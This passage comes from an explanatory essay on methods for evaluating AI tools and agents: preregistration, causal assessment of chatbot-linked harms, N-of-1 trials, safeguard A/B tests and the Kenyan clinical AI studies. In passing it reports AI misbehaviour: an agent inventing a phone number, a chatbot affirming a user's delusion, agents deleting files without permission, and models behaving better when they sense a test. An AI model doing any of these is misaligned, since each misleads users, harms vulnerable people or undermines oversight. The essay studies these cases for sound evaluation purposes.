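One company can do the same thing by itself. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many to conferences and announce only the acceptances. Luck would help, because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one in. The company Sakana did better when it tested its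 AI Scientist system at a conference workshop, disclosing that three papers had gone to the reviewers and one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

The best remedy is to announce attempts before they start. Researchers could publish the task, model, budget, number of attempts and definition of success, and promise to report the outcome whatever it is. If 20 people did so and one succeeded, we could estimate the success rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. This estimate is very imprecise, but it rules out that the agent usually works.

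Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers running open-world evaluations specify what they are measuring, record interventions, publish logs, monitor agents as they work, do dry runs and report costs. They also suggest giving success rates alongside the best result where possible. But announcing attempts is not among the six recommendations, so a researcher who follows them all could still run an evaluation five times and publish only the fifth.

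Dry runs need particular care because researchers can relabel a failed attempt as a "dry run" afterwards. CRUX avoided this in the app experiment by stopping its dry runs before submission. Kirgis and colleagues also reported two full pilot runs, with the model's reasoning switched off, that were too poor to send to the reviewers. Researchers could announce in advance which run will count.

Counting interventions guards against a different exaggeration, crediting an agent with work that people did. The count is useful only if researchers describe each intervention. Kirgis and colleagues list three: a repair to OpenClaw, a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. The repair supplied no ideas, but the agents learned from the rewrite request that their writing was poor, which they should have noticed themselves.

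Published logs let other people check such judgements and look for problems the researchers missed, though some problems may still go unnoticed. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the CRUX team needed more than one round of analysis to notice a made-up phone number.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Published accounts of harm, like incident counts, over-represent striking cases and can't show how often a harm occurs. Each account can still be good evidence about what happened to the person it describes.

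Doctors have long had to decide whether a drug caused a patient's illness. One common tool is a set of ten questions that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Four of them carry most of the weight:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the problem begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 |
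| Did it return when the patient started again? | +2 | −1 |

Suppose someone gets a rash two days after starting an antibiotic, and the doctor finds no other cause. The rash clears up when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they take it again. On the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, this case scores 7 points if the other answers are unknown, since unknown answers score 0. A total of 1 to 4 makes the drug a "possible" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite". Restarting the drug is informative because the rash might have appeared and cleared up by coincidence once, but is unlikely to return by coincidence just when the patient takes the drug again.

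We can ask the same questions about psychosis that follows heavy chatbot use. In 2025, Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered after a hospital stay and treatment with antipsychotic drugs, but became psychotic again three months later.

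The timing fits, which gives 2 points. But she had hardly slept before the first episode and was taking a prescription stimulant, and either of these can cause psychosis, so the score drops by a point. Her recovery is hard to interpret because she also received antipsychotic drugs in hospital. The relapse is just as hard to interpret, because by then she had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted the stimulant, as well as continuing to use chatbots heavily. If we score both the recovery and the relapse as unknown, the total is 1. If we count both fully as evidence that the chatbot was the cause, it is 4. On these four questions, the chatbot is a "possible" cause either way.

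The chatbot may still have contributed. The scale assesses one cause at a time, and psychosis may well need several, such as exhaustion, a stimulant and a chatbot that agrees with everything. The logs are better evidence for a narrower claim, that the chatbot reinforced a delusion once it had begun. That could matter a great deal to developers, because they can change how their chatbots respond to delusions even though they can't control the other causes.

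The drug questions fit chatbots imperfectly. A pill is the same for every patient, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Someone who is becoming psychotic may also start to use a chatbot more, in which case the illness causes the heavy use. Doctors could check this by comparing the dates of the chat logs with when relatives first noticed symptoms. They can't ethically ask a patient to go back to the chatbot to see whether the delusions return. Repeated on-off comparisons are suitable only for mild, reversible effects.

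### Tracing the steps

Another way to investigate a single case is to break the supposed cause into steps and look for evidence of each. Political scientists call this *process tracing* and use it for events that happen only once, such as the outbreak of a war.

A case that Eichenberger and colleagues published in 2025 shows why the steps matter. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet, so for three months he replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He was paranoid when he arrived in hospital and soon began hallucinating. He said he had got the idea after consulting ChatGPT.

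The case involves two causal claims, that the chatbot led the patient to take bromide and that the bromide caused his psychosis. The evidence for the second claim is excellent. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of psychosis, a blood test showed his bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit, and he recovered in hospital after he stopped taking it. The first claim is much less certain because the doctors couldn't see his conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide.

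*Bayes' rule* shows how much this test should change our minds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that, from the man's own account, we think it 60% likely that ChatGPT gave him the idea. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If it did give him the idea, there might be an 80% chance that it would mention bromide again when the doctors asked. If he got the idea elsewhere, the chance might be 40%, since ChatGPT could mention bromide to the doctors without ever having mentioned it to him. So

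odds after the evidence = 1.5 × (0.80 / 0.40) = 3

which is a probability of 75%. The test helps, but not very much, because its result would be fairly likely in either case.

His actual conversation would have been far more useful. Suppose the chance of it containing a suggestion of bromide, dated before his purchase, is 90% if ChatGPT was the source and 3% if it wasn't. Finding one would raise the probability that ChatGPT was the source from the original 60% to about 98%, while finding none would lower it to about 13%. Evidence for a claim is strongest when we would expect to see it if the claim is true and would hardly ever see it otherwise.

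These percentages are guesses, and an investigator who wants to blame the chatbot can choose ones that support that conclusion. Investigators can reduce this risk by writing the percentages down before looking at the evidence and checking whether the conclusion holds with less favourable ones. They also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If the man's family repeated what he had told them, their account would add almost nothing to his.

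Even a full transcript of the conversation wouldn't show what he would have done without ChatGPT. He might have found bromide through a search engine a day later. We would want to know what else he read, and whether other sources would have warned him that bromide is poisonous.

AI agents often leave much better records than patients do, and investigators of several incidents in 2026 could use logs to examine why the agents acted as they did, as well as the outcome. Researchers can also restore an agent to an exact earlier state and change one thing, which doctors can't do with a patient. To find out why the CRUX agent invented a phone number, they could restore it to the moment when it reached Apple's form, then run that step 50 times with the instruction to avoid unnecessary help and 50 times without it.

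## Can one user or one system serve as its own control?

Researchers can measure the same programmer many times, sometimes with an AI tool and sometimes without, although they can't reset her between measurements as they can an AI agent. Because she is the same person in both conditions, her talent and temperament can't explain a difference between them. The difference could still come from things that change over time, such as the difficulty of her work.

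### Switching a tool on and off

Suppose a programmer finishes 5 tasks a week for a month without an AI assistant (phase A), then 7 a week for a month with it (phase B). The assistant may have helped, or her work may have become easier that month. In a *reversal design*, she then stops using the assistant for a month and uses it again for another, so the order is ABAB. If her output drops back to 5 and then returns to 7, any other cause would have had to raise her output, lower it and raise it again, each time in the month when she switched.

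A reversal design needs a stable baseline. Suppose a user works without an assistant, then with it, then repeats both phases. The assistant is useless, but she is getting faster anyway and finishes 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 tasks a week in the four phases. She averages 5.5 without the assistant and 6 with it, so the assistant appears to help. A chart would reveal the mistake, because her output doesn't fall when she stops using the assistant. The order ABBA (without, with, with, without) would avoid it, because both averages would be 5.75.

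In an *N-of-1 trial*, the order of treatments is random. The programmer might toss a coin each morning to decide whether to use the assistant, so that she can't save it for days when she feels energetic. The idea is about as old as the modern clinical trial. Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, trace it to 1950, when Quin and colleagues gave arthritis patients randomly chosen treatments at successive visits. Doctors have long tried one treatment after another on the same patient, but Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, note that these informal attempts are often misleading because illnesses come and go by themselves and patients like to please their doctors.

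Both designs work best when the effect starts and stops quickly. They also need little *carryover*, meaning effects of one condition that persist into the next. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) explains that an N-of-1 trial can measure how a workout changes a person's blood sugar the same day, but is poorly suited to studying a marker that reflects the past three months. Similarly, a programmer could test whether AI helps her fix small bugs, but not whether it makes her a better engineer over five years.

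### An average over one person's days

An N-of-1 trial estimates

individual effect = average over one person's days of (outcome with the tool − outcome without it)

On any one day, a programmer's output with an AI assistant and their output without it can't both be observed. Daza calls the average difference between the two, taken over one person's days, the average period treatment effect. A programmer deciding whether to keep paying for the assistant needs this figure, while a company buying it for everyone needs the average effect over its staff, which an ordinary trial estimates.

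One comparison per person isn't enough to estimate individual effects. Suppose a tool saves every programmer 10 minutes a task on average, but chance typically shifts the difference between two tasks by 20 minutes. If each programmer does one task with the tool and one without, about 31% of them will appear slower with it, although it helps them all. Konigorski and colleagues report that people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time often don't respond when researchers repeat the comparison.

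An individual effect may not last. Piccininni and colleagues define it for someone with a particular set of characteristics at the start of the trial, so a programmer who later changes jobs or learns a new language may need to test the tool again.

### What five coin tosses can show

Suppose a programmer sorts ten tasks into five pairs of similar difficulty. She flips a coin to decide which task in each pair to do with AI. For each pair, she subtracts the time with AI from the time without it, and finds that AI saved 30, 10, 25, 5 and 20 minutes, or 90 minutes in total.

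To find out whether this could be luck, we suppose AI makes no difference to how long any task takes. Each task would then have taken the same time however the coin fell. If it had fallen the other way for the first pair, she would have recorded a loss of 30 minutes instead of a saving of 30. We can work out what she would have recorded for every possible set of tosses. There are 2⁵ = 32 sets, all equally likely, and these are a few of them.

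| Pairs where the coin falls the other way | Minutes saved in each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 30, 10, 25, 5, 20 | 90 |
| Fourth | 30, 10, 25, −5, 20 | 80 |
| Second | 30, −10, 25, 5, 20 | 70 |
| First and third | −30, 10, −25, 5, 20 | −20 |
| All five | −30, −10, −25, −5, −20 | −90 |

Only one set in 32 gives a total of 90 or more, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. This is a *randomisation test*. It needs no assumption about how task times vary, because the probabilities come entirely from the coin tosses.

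With four pairs, there would be only 16 sets of tosses, so the p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. Even if AI saved ten hours on every task, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold. The test is also one-sided, so it can detect only savings. To detect a slowdown too, the programmer would have to count the −90 as equally extreme. That would double the p-value to 0.06, so she would need a sixth pair.

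The same method also gives a minimum saving. If AI saved exactly 4 minutes on every task, subtracting 4 minutes from each result would leave only the effect of luck. All five results are still positive after the subtraction, so the test rejects a constant saving of 4 minutes as firmly as it rejects no saving. The same is true of any constant saving below 5 minutes, the smallest of the five results.

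Five pairs are enough only if all or nearly all of them favour AI. If the fourth pair had shown a loss of 5 minutes, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.06. If AI really does help, and each pair has an 80% chance of favouring it, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so this small trial would usually miss the benefit.

The number of possible sequences depends on the method of randomisation, and *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (Malenica, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares several. If the programmer chose any five of her ten tasks at random, there would be 252 possible choices instead of 32, and the p-value could be as low as 0.004. But she would lose the benefit of comparing tasks of similar difficulty. In an ABAB design, if a coin decided only which phase came first in each half, there would be four possible orders, and the p-value could never be below 0.25.

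People who experiment on themselves also tend to check the results as they go, which Malenica and colleagues call "peeking". If they test a useless tool at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a result is significant, their chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. To avoid this, they can fix the number of tasks in advance or use Malenica and colleagues' method, which gives intervals that remain valid whenever they check.

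### When an effect outlasts the tool

Carryover doesn't invalidate the p-value, because a tool with no effect has nothing to carry over, but it can badly distort the estimated size of the effect. In *Person as Population*, Daza (2019) imagines a person whose outcome is 1 in any untreated period, 6 in a treated period that follows an untreated one, and 2 in a treated period that follows another treated one. If a coin toss decides whether each period is treated, the treated periods average 4, so the effect appears to be 3. If the person used the treatment all the time, the outcome would be 2, a gain of only 1.

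Researchers often leave a gap, called a washout, between conditions. In a trial that Daza and colleagues ran on two of themselves, two normal nights followed each night of four hours' sleep or less before the next comparison. The results of such trials can be fragile. In this one, only one of the two supplied enough data to analyse. The first analysis of the eight periods found that lack of sleep slightly raised blood sugar (p = 0.02), but the effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other influences (p = 0.66).

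Liang and Recht offer a way to measure carryover instead of waiting for it to pass. Suppose AI saves a programmer 20 minutes on the day she uses it, but she spends 5 minutes the next day repairing its mistakes. If she tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to use AI, her AI days will save her an average of 20 minutes compared with her other days, because both kinds of day are equally likely to follow an AI day. She can then measure the 5-minute loss by comparing all the days that follow an AI day with all the days that don't. Using AI every day would therefore save her 20 − 5, or 15, minutes a day.

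If she simply alternated, every day without AI would follow a day with it, so all the repairs would fall on the days without AI and the tool would seem to save 25 minutes. Liang and Recht's method assumes that effects add up and stay the same over time, which won't be true of someone still learning to use the tool.

### People learn, forget and notice

A washout period cannot remove what a person has learned. If an AI assistant shows a programmer how a library works, she will be faster on her next task without it, and comparing her work with and without the assistant will understate how much it helped. If she relies on the assistant for months and her own skills fade, she will be slower without it than she was before she started, and the comparison will exaggerate its value to a new user.

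How using an AI tool affects later work without it depends on the tool and the task. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 275 students, in which those who had either of two AI tools scored higher on an exercise but learned no more than the others, judging by a test without AI. Switching those students back to working alone would have given a fairly clean comparison. It would not have done so in Bastani's experiment, where practice with ordinary GPT-4 left students worse at working alone.

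Users also know whether they have the tool. A programmer who likes AI may work harder on her AI days, or spend longer polishing her work on the others. She can ask a colleague to judge her work without telling him how she did it, but that won't equalise her effort. The difference between two versions of a tool is easier to hide. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week double-blind trial in which 81 people used a version of the Woebot chatbot with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The programmer could run a similar test on herself, using software that picks one of two models each morning without showing her which. This would show which model is better for her, but not whether she is better off with AI than without it.

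Finally, the developer may update the model partway through. If the programmer does both tasks in a pair within a few days, an update will seldom fall between them. Her average will still combine results from the old and new models, so she should record which version she used each time.

### Starting people at different times

In a *multiple baseline* design, several people start using a tool at different times and keep it, so the evaluator never has to take it away. These invented figures show tasks finished per week.

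| | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–5 | Weeks 6–7 | Weeks 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (starts in week 4) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben (starts in week 6) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Chloe (starts in week 8) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Each of the three people's output rises when they get the tool. An easier project or a new manager would probably have affected all three at once. The staggered roll-out to customer-support agents works similarly, except that here researchers choose the dates and follow each person closely.

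Staggered starts are better than reversal when an effect is likely to last, or when it would be wrong to withdraw something that helps. *Effects of a developmental dyslexia remediation protocol* describes a plan to train four children and explains that they can't return to baseline because the benefits should persist. An AI tutor poses the same problem. Reversal is better for a tool whose help ends when the user closes it, such as a program that transcribes meetings, because each person supplies several comparisons instead of one.

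Researchers can assign the starting dates at random. In *Reducing aggressive behavior in forensic inpatients with virtual reality aggression prevention training*, ten people had baselines of five to nine weeks, and two people, chosen at random, started the training each week. There were 113,400 ways to assign them, more than enough for a randomisation test. Ana, Ben and Chloe can start in only six different orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/6. A fourth person would lower the minimum to 1/24, or about 0.04.

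Many researchers instead wait for each baseline to stabilise. *The Impact of STEM Activities on Social Skills and Emotional–Behavioral Outcomes* required five stable measurements before the first child could start, and the second child started only after the first had clearly improved. This makes a chart easier to read, but it lets the data influence the starting date. If a researcher starts someone after a run of bad weeks, the next few weeks will probably be better even without the intervention. A compromise is to wait until the baseline is stable and then choose the starting week at random.

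The people also have to be independent of each other. If Ana shows Ben her favourite AI tricks in week 4, his baseline may rise before he officially starts.

### Few people have tried this with AI

Very few single-system studies of AI tools exist so far, and most involve a handful of students. *Single-Case Analysis of AI's Role in Action Plan Development for College Students*, a conference abstract by Devine, Jensen and colleagues (2026), describes an ABAB study with college students who have intellectual disabilities. It reports that generative AI immediately improved the students' plans for reaching personal goals, but gives no figures. *The Impact of ChatGPT as a Brainstorming Tool* staggered when five gifted students of Arabic at Kuwait University started using ChatGPT 3.5 to prepare persuasive essays.

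In a German study, *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills*, Hoff, Grünke and colleagues (2026) followed six ninth-graders with learning disabilities through 21 sessions. Each of the four ABAB phases had five sessions, and a follow-up without AI came after them. The students wrote more, and better, in the phases with ChatGPT's feedback, but the cause is still uncertain despite the careful schedule.

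But the ChatGPT sessions also changed how the students worked. In the baseline sessions, they did mindfulness exercises and then wrote freely, whereas in the ChatGPT sessions they planned, drafted and revised their texts in a set sequence. The planning and revising may have produced much of the improvement. A third kind of session, with the same planning and revising but no ChatGPT, would have separated their effect from ChatGPT's. Hoff and colleagues also say that the students gradually internalised the feedback routine, so the second baseline was not a true return to the first.

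*Agentic coding* (2026), published on a programmer's website, is the closest thing to a proper N-of-1 trial. The programmer estimated how long each of 52 tasks would take by hand before tossing a coin to decide whether to give it to an AI agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result of the toss couldn't affect the estimate. By the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow tasks, the 27 AI tasks took 34% longer than estimated and the other 25 took 8% longer. AI appears to have added about 24% to the time.

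The post's title describes this as no effect on speed, but its summary concludes that AI is slower. The data don't show which is right. The spread of the published figures suggests a 95% interval from about 14% less time with AI to nearly 80% more. The author would need roughly 150 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true slowdown of 24%. At the pace of the first 52 tasks, that would take more than two and a half years, and by then few people would still be interested in the same model.

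*Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) reports the same difficulty for another programmer, who was a median of 21% slower with AI. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the programmer calculated that it would take another four months of data to find out whether AI was helping or hurting. Both programmers can reasonably rule out a tenfold speed-up on the tasks they tried. But one person's ordinary work usually varies too much for them to measure a smaller effect before the tool changes.

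### Combining many individual trials

Five programmers with four pairs of tasks each couldn't reach the 5% threshold separately, but pooling their results gives 20 coin tosses and more than a million possible sequences. Pooling also changes the claim being tested, which is now that AI made no difference to any of the five programmers. METR (2026) in effect pools many small N-of-1 trials by randomising each developer's tasks.

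Pooling can also improve the estimate for each person, which Konigorski and colleagues call borrowing strength. The usual method takes a weighted average:

improved estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

where

w = variance of true effects between people / (variance of true effects between people + variance of own result due to luck)

Suppose a programmer's own trial shows a saving of 30 minutes a day, and the group average is 10. True effects typically differ between people by about 10 minutes, and luck typically moves one person's result by 20. Then w, the weight on her own result, is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2, and her improved estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 minutes. If she collected enough data to cut the influence of luck to 5 minutes and still measured a saving of 30, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 26.

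Pooling one user's results with a group's improves her estimate only if she resembles the others in the group. For an expert in a rare programming language, an average from web developers could make the estimate worse. The pooled average also reflects people who volunteer to time their own work for months, and they may not be typical users.

Pooling N-of-1 trials could help test chatbots that give health advice. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes that an AI model suggest what might help a particular person, who would then check the suggestion with an N-of-1 trial if the uncertainty is high. For example, someone with poor sleep might give up afternoon coffee on randomly chosen days. Her trial would test one piece of advice, but if several hundred people tested the advice they received, researchers could estimate how often the model's suggestions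 work.

### A subject that can be reset

Most of these problems disappear when the subject is the AI model itself. Its developer can run two identical copies on the same request, with a safeguard added to only one. The copies share no memory, so nothing carries over from one to the other, and there are no fatigue or practice effects.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, once with a new safeguard and once without.

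| | Misbehaves with safeguard | Behaves with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves without safeguard | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Behaves without safeguard | 4 | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

Misbehaviour falls from 40 cases to 22 with the safeguard. Because the company used the same tasks for both conditions, chance would typically move this difference of 18 by only about 5, compared with about 8 if the tasks had been different. The randomisation test uses only the 26 tasks on which the two runs differ, and 22 of them favour the safeguard. If the safeguard did nothing, a split at least that favourable would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

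The four tasks in the bottom left don't prove that the safeguard sometimes causes misbehaviour, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and two runs of the same task can differ even if nothing else has changed. The company could run each of the four tasks 50 times with the safeguard and 50 times without it. If the agent misbehaved on one of them in 15 runs with the safeguard and 1 run without it, the safeguard would almost certainly be making that task more dangerous.

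A reset doesn't remove evaluation awareness, which could make the agent behave well both with and without the safeguard and hide the safeguard's value. The safeguard itself may even reveal the test. An instruction never to delete files without permission could make a task look like a test of whether the agent deletes files, and the agent might then behave better than it would with the same instruction in ordinary work.

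Running one model many times does not produce a sample of many models. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool that lets researchers run a psychology study on AI models in place of people, and displays the model, the participants' profiles and the sample size. A sample of 500 such participants may be 500 runs of one model with different descriptions attached. Like 500 blood tests from one patient, these runs can give a very precise picture of how that model responds to the study, but they don't show how other models would respond.

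The cost of this depends on how much models differ. If researchers test M models with n paired runs each, the typical error in the average effect across models is

√(τ² / M + σ² / (M × n))

where τ is how much the true effect varies between models and σ is how much the result varies between runs. Suppose a safeguard's effect varies by 5 percentage points between models and by 50 between runs. With 10,000 runs of one model, the typical error is 5.0 points, and nearly all of it comes from having only one model. With 100 runs of each of ten models, a tenth of the work, the error is 2.2 points.

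Ten models from one company, or ten trained on much the same text, are probably similar, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would. A company that only wants to know whether the safeguard works on the model it is about to release can test that model alone, but it needs a wide range of tasks. The same arithmetic applies to tasks, so 10,000 runs of one task provide little evidence about the others.

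### When a reset fails

Some AI systems keep notes from earlier conversations. If an agent writes down in its first run that a certain file is protected, it may leave the file alone in the second run whether or not the safeguard is on. Researchers can prevent this by resetting the notes along with the model between runs. But to learn how a safeguard works after months of accumulated memory, they have to let several copies of the system build up their own memories from the start. Each copy then counts as one subject, however many tasks it does.

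The outside world is harder to restore. An agent that registers a username in its first run will find it taken in the second. If the CRUX researchers had submitted their breathing app again to test different instructions, Apple's reviewers might have recognised it. Researchers can reset a simulated environment, as in OpenAI's replays of real tasks, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real environment.

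Companies can instead treat a live system as the subject of an N-of-1 trial. According to Liang and Recht, Netflix and LinkedIn test their recommendation and matching algorithms this way, and in one published experiment users saw randomly chosen versions of an app for 30 minutes at a time. A company could toss a coin every hour to decide whether its agents run with an extra safety check. Carryover is again a problem, because a faulty file from an hour without the check may cause a failure in the next hour, when the check is on. The company could ignore failures that began in an earlier hour, or measure the delayed effect as Liang and Recht do.

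Outside researchers who use a model over the internet also run the risk that the developer will change it without telling them. Suppose they do all the runs without a safeguard on Monday and all the runs with it on Wednesday, and the developer updates the model on Tuesday. They will mistake the effect of the update for that of the safeguard. If they mix the two kinds of run in random order, the update will affect both about equally, though the result will be an average over two versions of the model.

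Researchers can check whether the model has changed by sending it the same 500 requests every day. If it refused 20% of them on Monday and 30% on Wednesday, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would typically move the difference by less than 3 percentage points. This test could easily miss a smaller change. Researchers can rule out hidden updates completely only if they run the model from their own copy of its files, and most developers of the strongest models don't release those files.

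## How well do non-randomised findings match randomised ones?

Researchers can test how far to trust non-randomised evidence by studying the same question with and without randomisation and comparing the answers. Economists, medical researchers and an advertising platform have made hundreds of these comparisons. Two studies of one AI tool in Kenyan clinics disagree for a reason other than randomisation.

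### One tool, two studies

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green light means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who still makes every decision.

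*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool read the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

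Both studies were randomised, so confounding is a poor explanation for why only one reported a benefit as its headline result. Korom and colleagues call theirs a "quality improvement study", which suggests that it was not randomised, but Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic.

The version of the tool doesn't explain much either. Both studies used GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call the earlier tool "almost identical" to theirs. The main difference is the headline measure the researchers chose.

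| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and feedback from March 2025 | No added incentives |
| Quality of treatment decisions, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors | Higher odds of an appropriate plan (odds ratio 1.71) |
| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after 8 days | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure within 14 days |

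The two studies agree where they measured similar things. Both found better decisions in the notes, and neither found a significant difference in how patients fared.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures in the trial, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. Chance had spread the two groups unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison partly reflects those differences rather than the tool's effect. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it is still compatible with no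 effect.

### Why fewer errors might not mean healthier patients

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure, so most errors can't have led to one. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients at these clinics have conditions that clear up by themselves.

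The trial could easily have missed a benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, detecting the change would take about 134,000 patients, according to the usual sample-size calculation with the trial's own allowance for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

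Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The physicians judged each visit by its notes, and by the end of the first study clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who examines patients as before but writes more down will tend to get a better rating. Longer notes are less likely to explain why wrong prescriptions became rarer.

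Korom and colleagues found 22% fewer treatment errors when GPT-4.1 rated the visits, compared with 13% fewer when physicians rated them. They suggest this might be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. One language model had been prompting the clinicians to improve their notes, and another then marked those notes.

The Kenyan studies therefore mainly illustrate a problem with construct validity. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) make the same criticism of medical AI in general in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, and compare the situation to a period when drug trials relied too heavily on laboratory measurements instead of patients' health.

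METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools showed that people's impressions can be far from a randomised result. The larger tests of statistical methods for analysing records come from other fields.

### Job training

In the 1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work gave up to a year of training to people who had great difficulty finding jobs, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and women on welfare. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of some 6,600 people to a control group. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used the results to test the statistical methods of his day. Imbens and Xu describe the test and repeat it with modern methods in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024).

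LaLonde kept the people who had received the training but replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys. He then adjusted for differences such as age, education and past earnings. The experiment had shown that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups, many of his estimates were large and negative, implying that training had reduced earnings.

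The survey groups were very different from the trainees. Men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the averages in the two main survey groups were $14,000 and $19,000. The estimates also varied widely with the method and the comparison group. *Labour by Design* (2022) notes that the standard statistical checks didn't help identify which estimates were closest to the truth.

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reported much better results for a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings they also knew. Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data on the same men. The experimental estimate of the effect of training for this group was $1,794.

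| Comparison group | Unadjusted difference in earnings | Estimates with modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
| Second survey | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |

One thing that made the estimates more consistent was *overlap*, which means that for each trainee the survey contains somebody similar who had no training. When Imbens and Xu discarded people without a good match, the choice of method mattered much less. But agreement between methods didn't guarantee the right answer. With the second survey, the remaining estimates were all negative, while the experimental result for the matching trainees was $306. (The samples were by then so small that chance could explain the gap.)

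Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test by estimating the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect must be zero, but every method gave a large negative figure with both surveys. The trainees evidently differed from the survey groups in ways that the remaining data didn't capture, so the close match with the first survey looks partly lucky. When Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates were again negative.

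They conclude that a non-randomised estimate can be highly credible if checks such as the placebo test support it, and isn't credible otherwise. Their example of one that passes comes from a study of lottery players, which had data on six years of each player's earnings before the draw. Companies that study AI tools could often collect a similar history, because many already have years of output records for each employee.

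### Drugs

The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which reported in 2023, used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials, following the principles of target trial emulation. The correlation between its results and those of the real trials was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 16 trials that researchers could imitate most closely with the claims data, the correlation was 0.93.

Both figures probably overstate how closely the method reproduces trial results. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that the project chose trials that looked possible to replicate from such data. The researchers also identified the 16 closer imitations in an exploratory analysis after the main one.

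In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, Heyard and colleagues looked for the causes of the disagreements. Three features of the trials explained a substantial share of them:

- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record which drugs a patient receives.
- Patients had to stop some of their existing drugs when they joined the trial, which would be unusual in ordinary care.
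- The drug took a long time to work.

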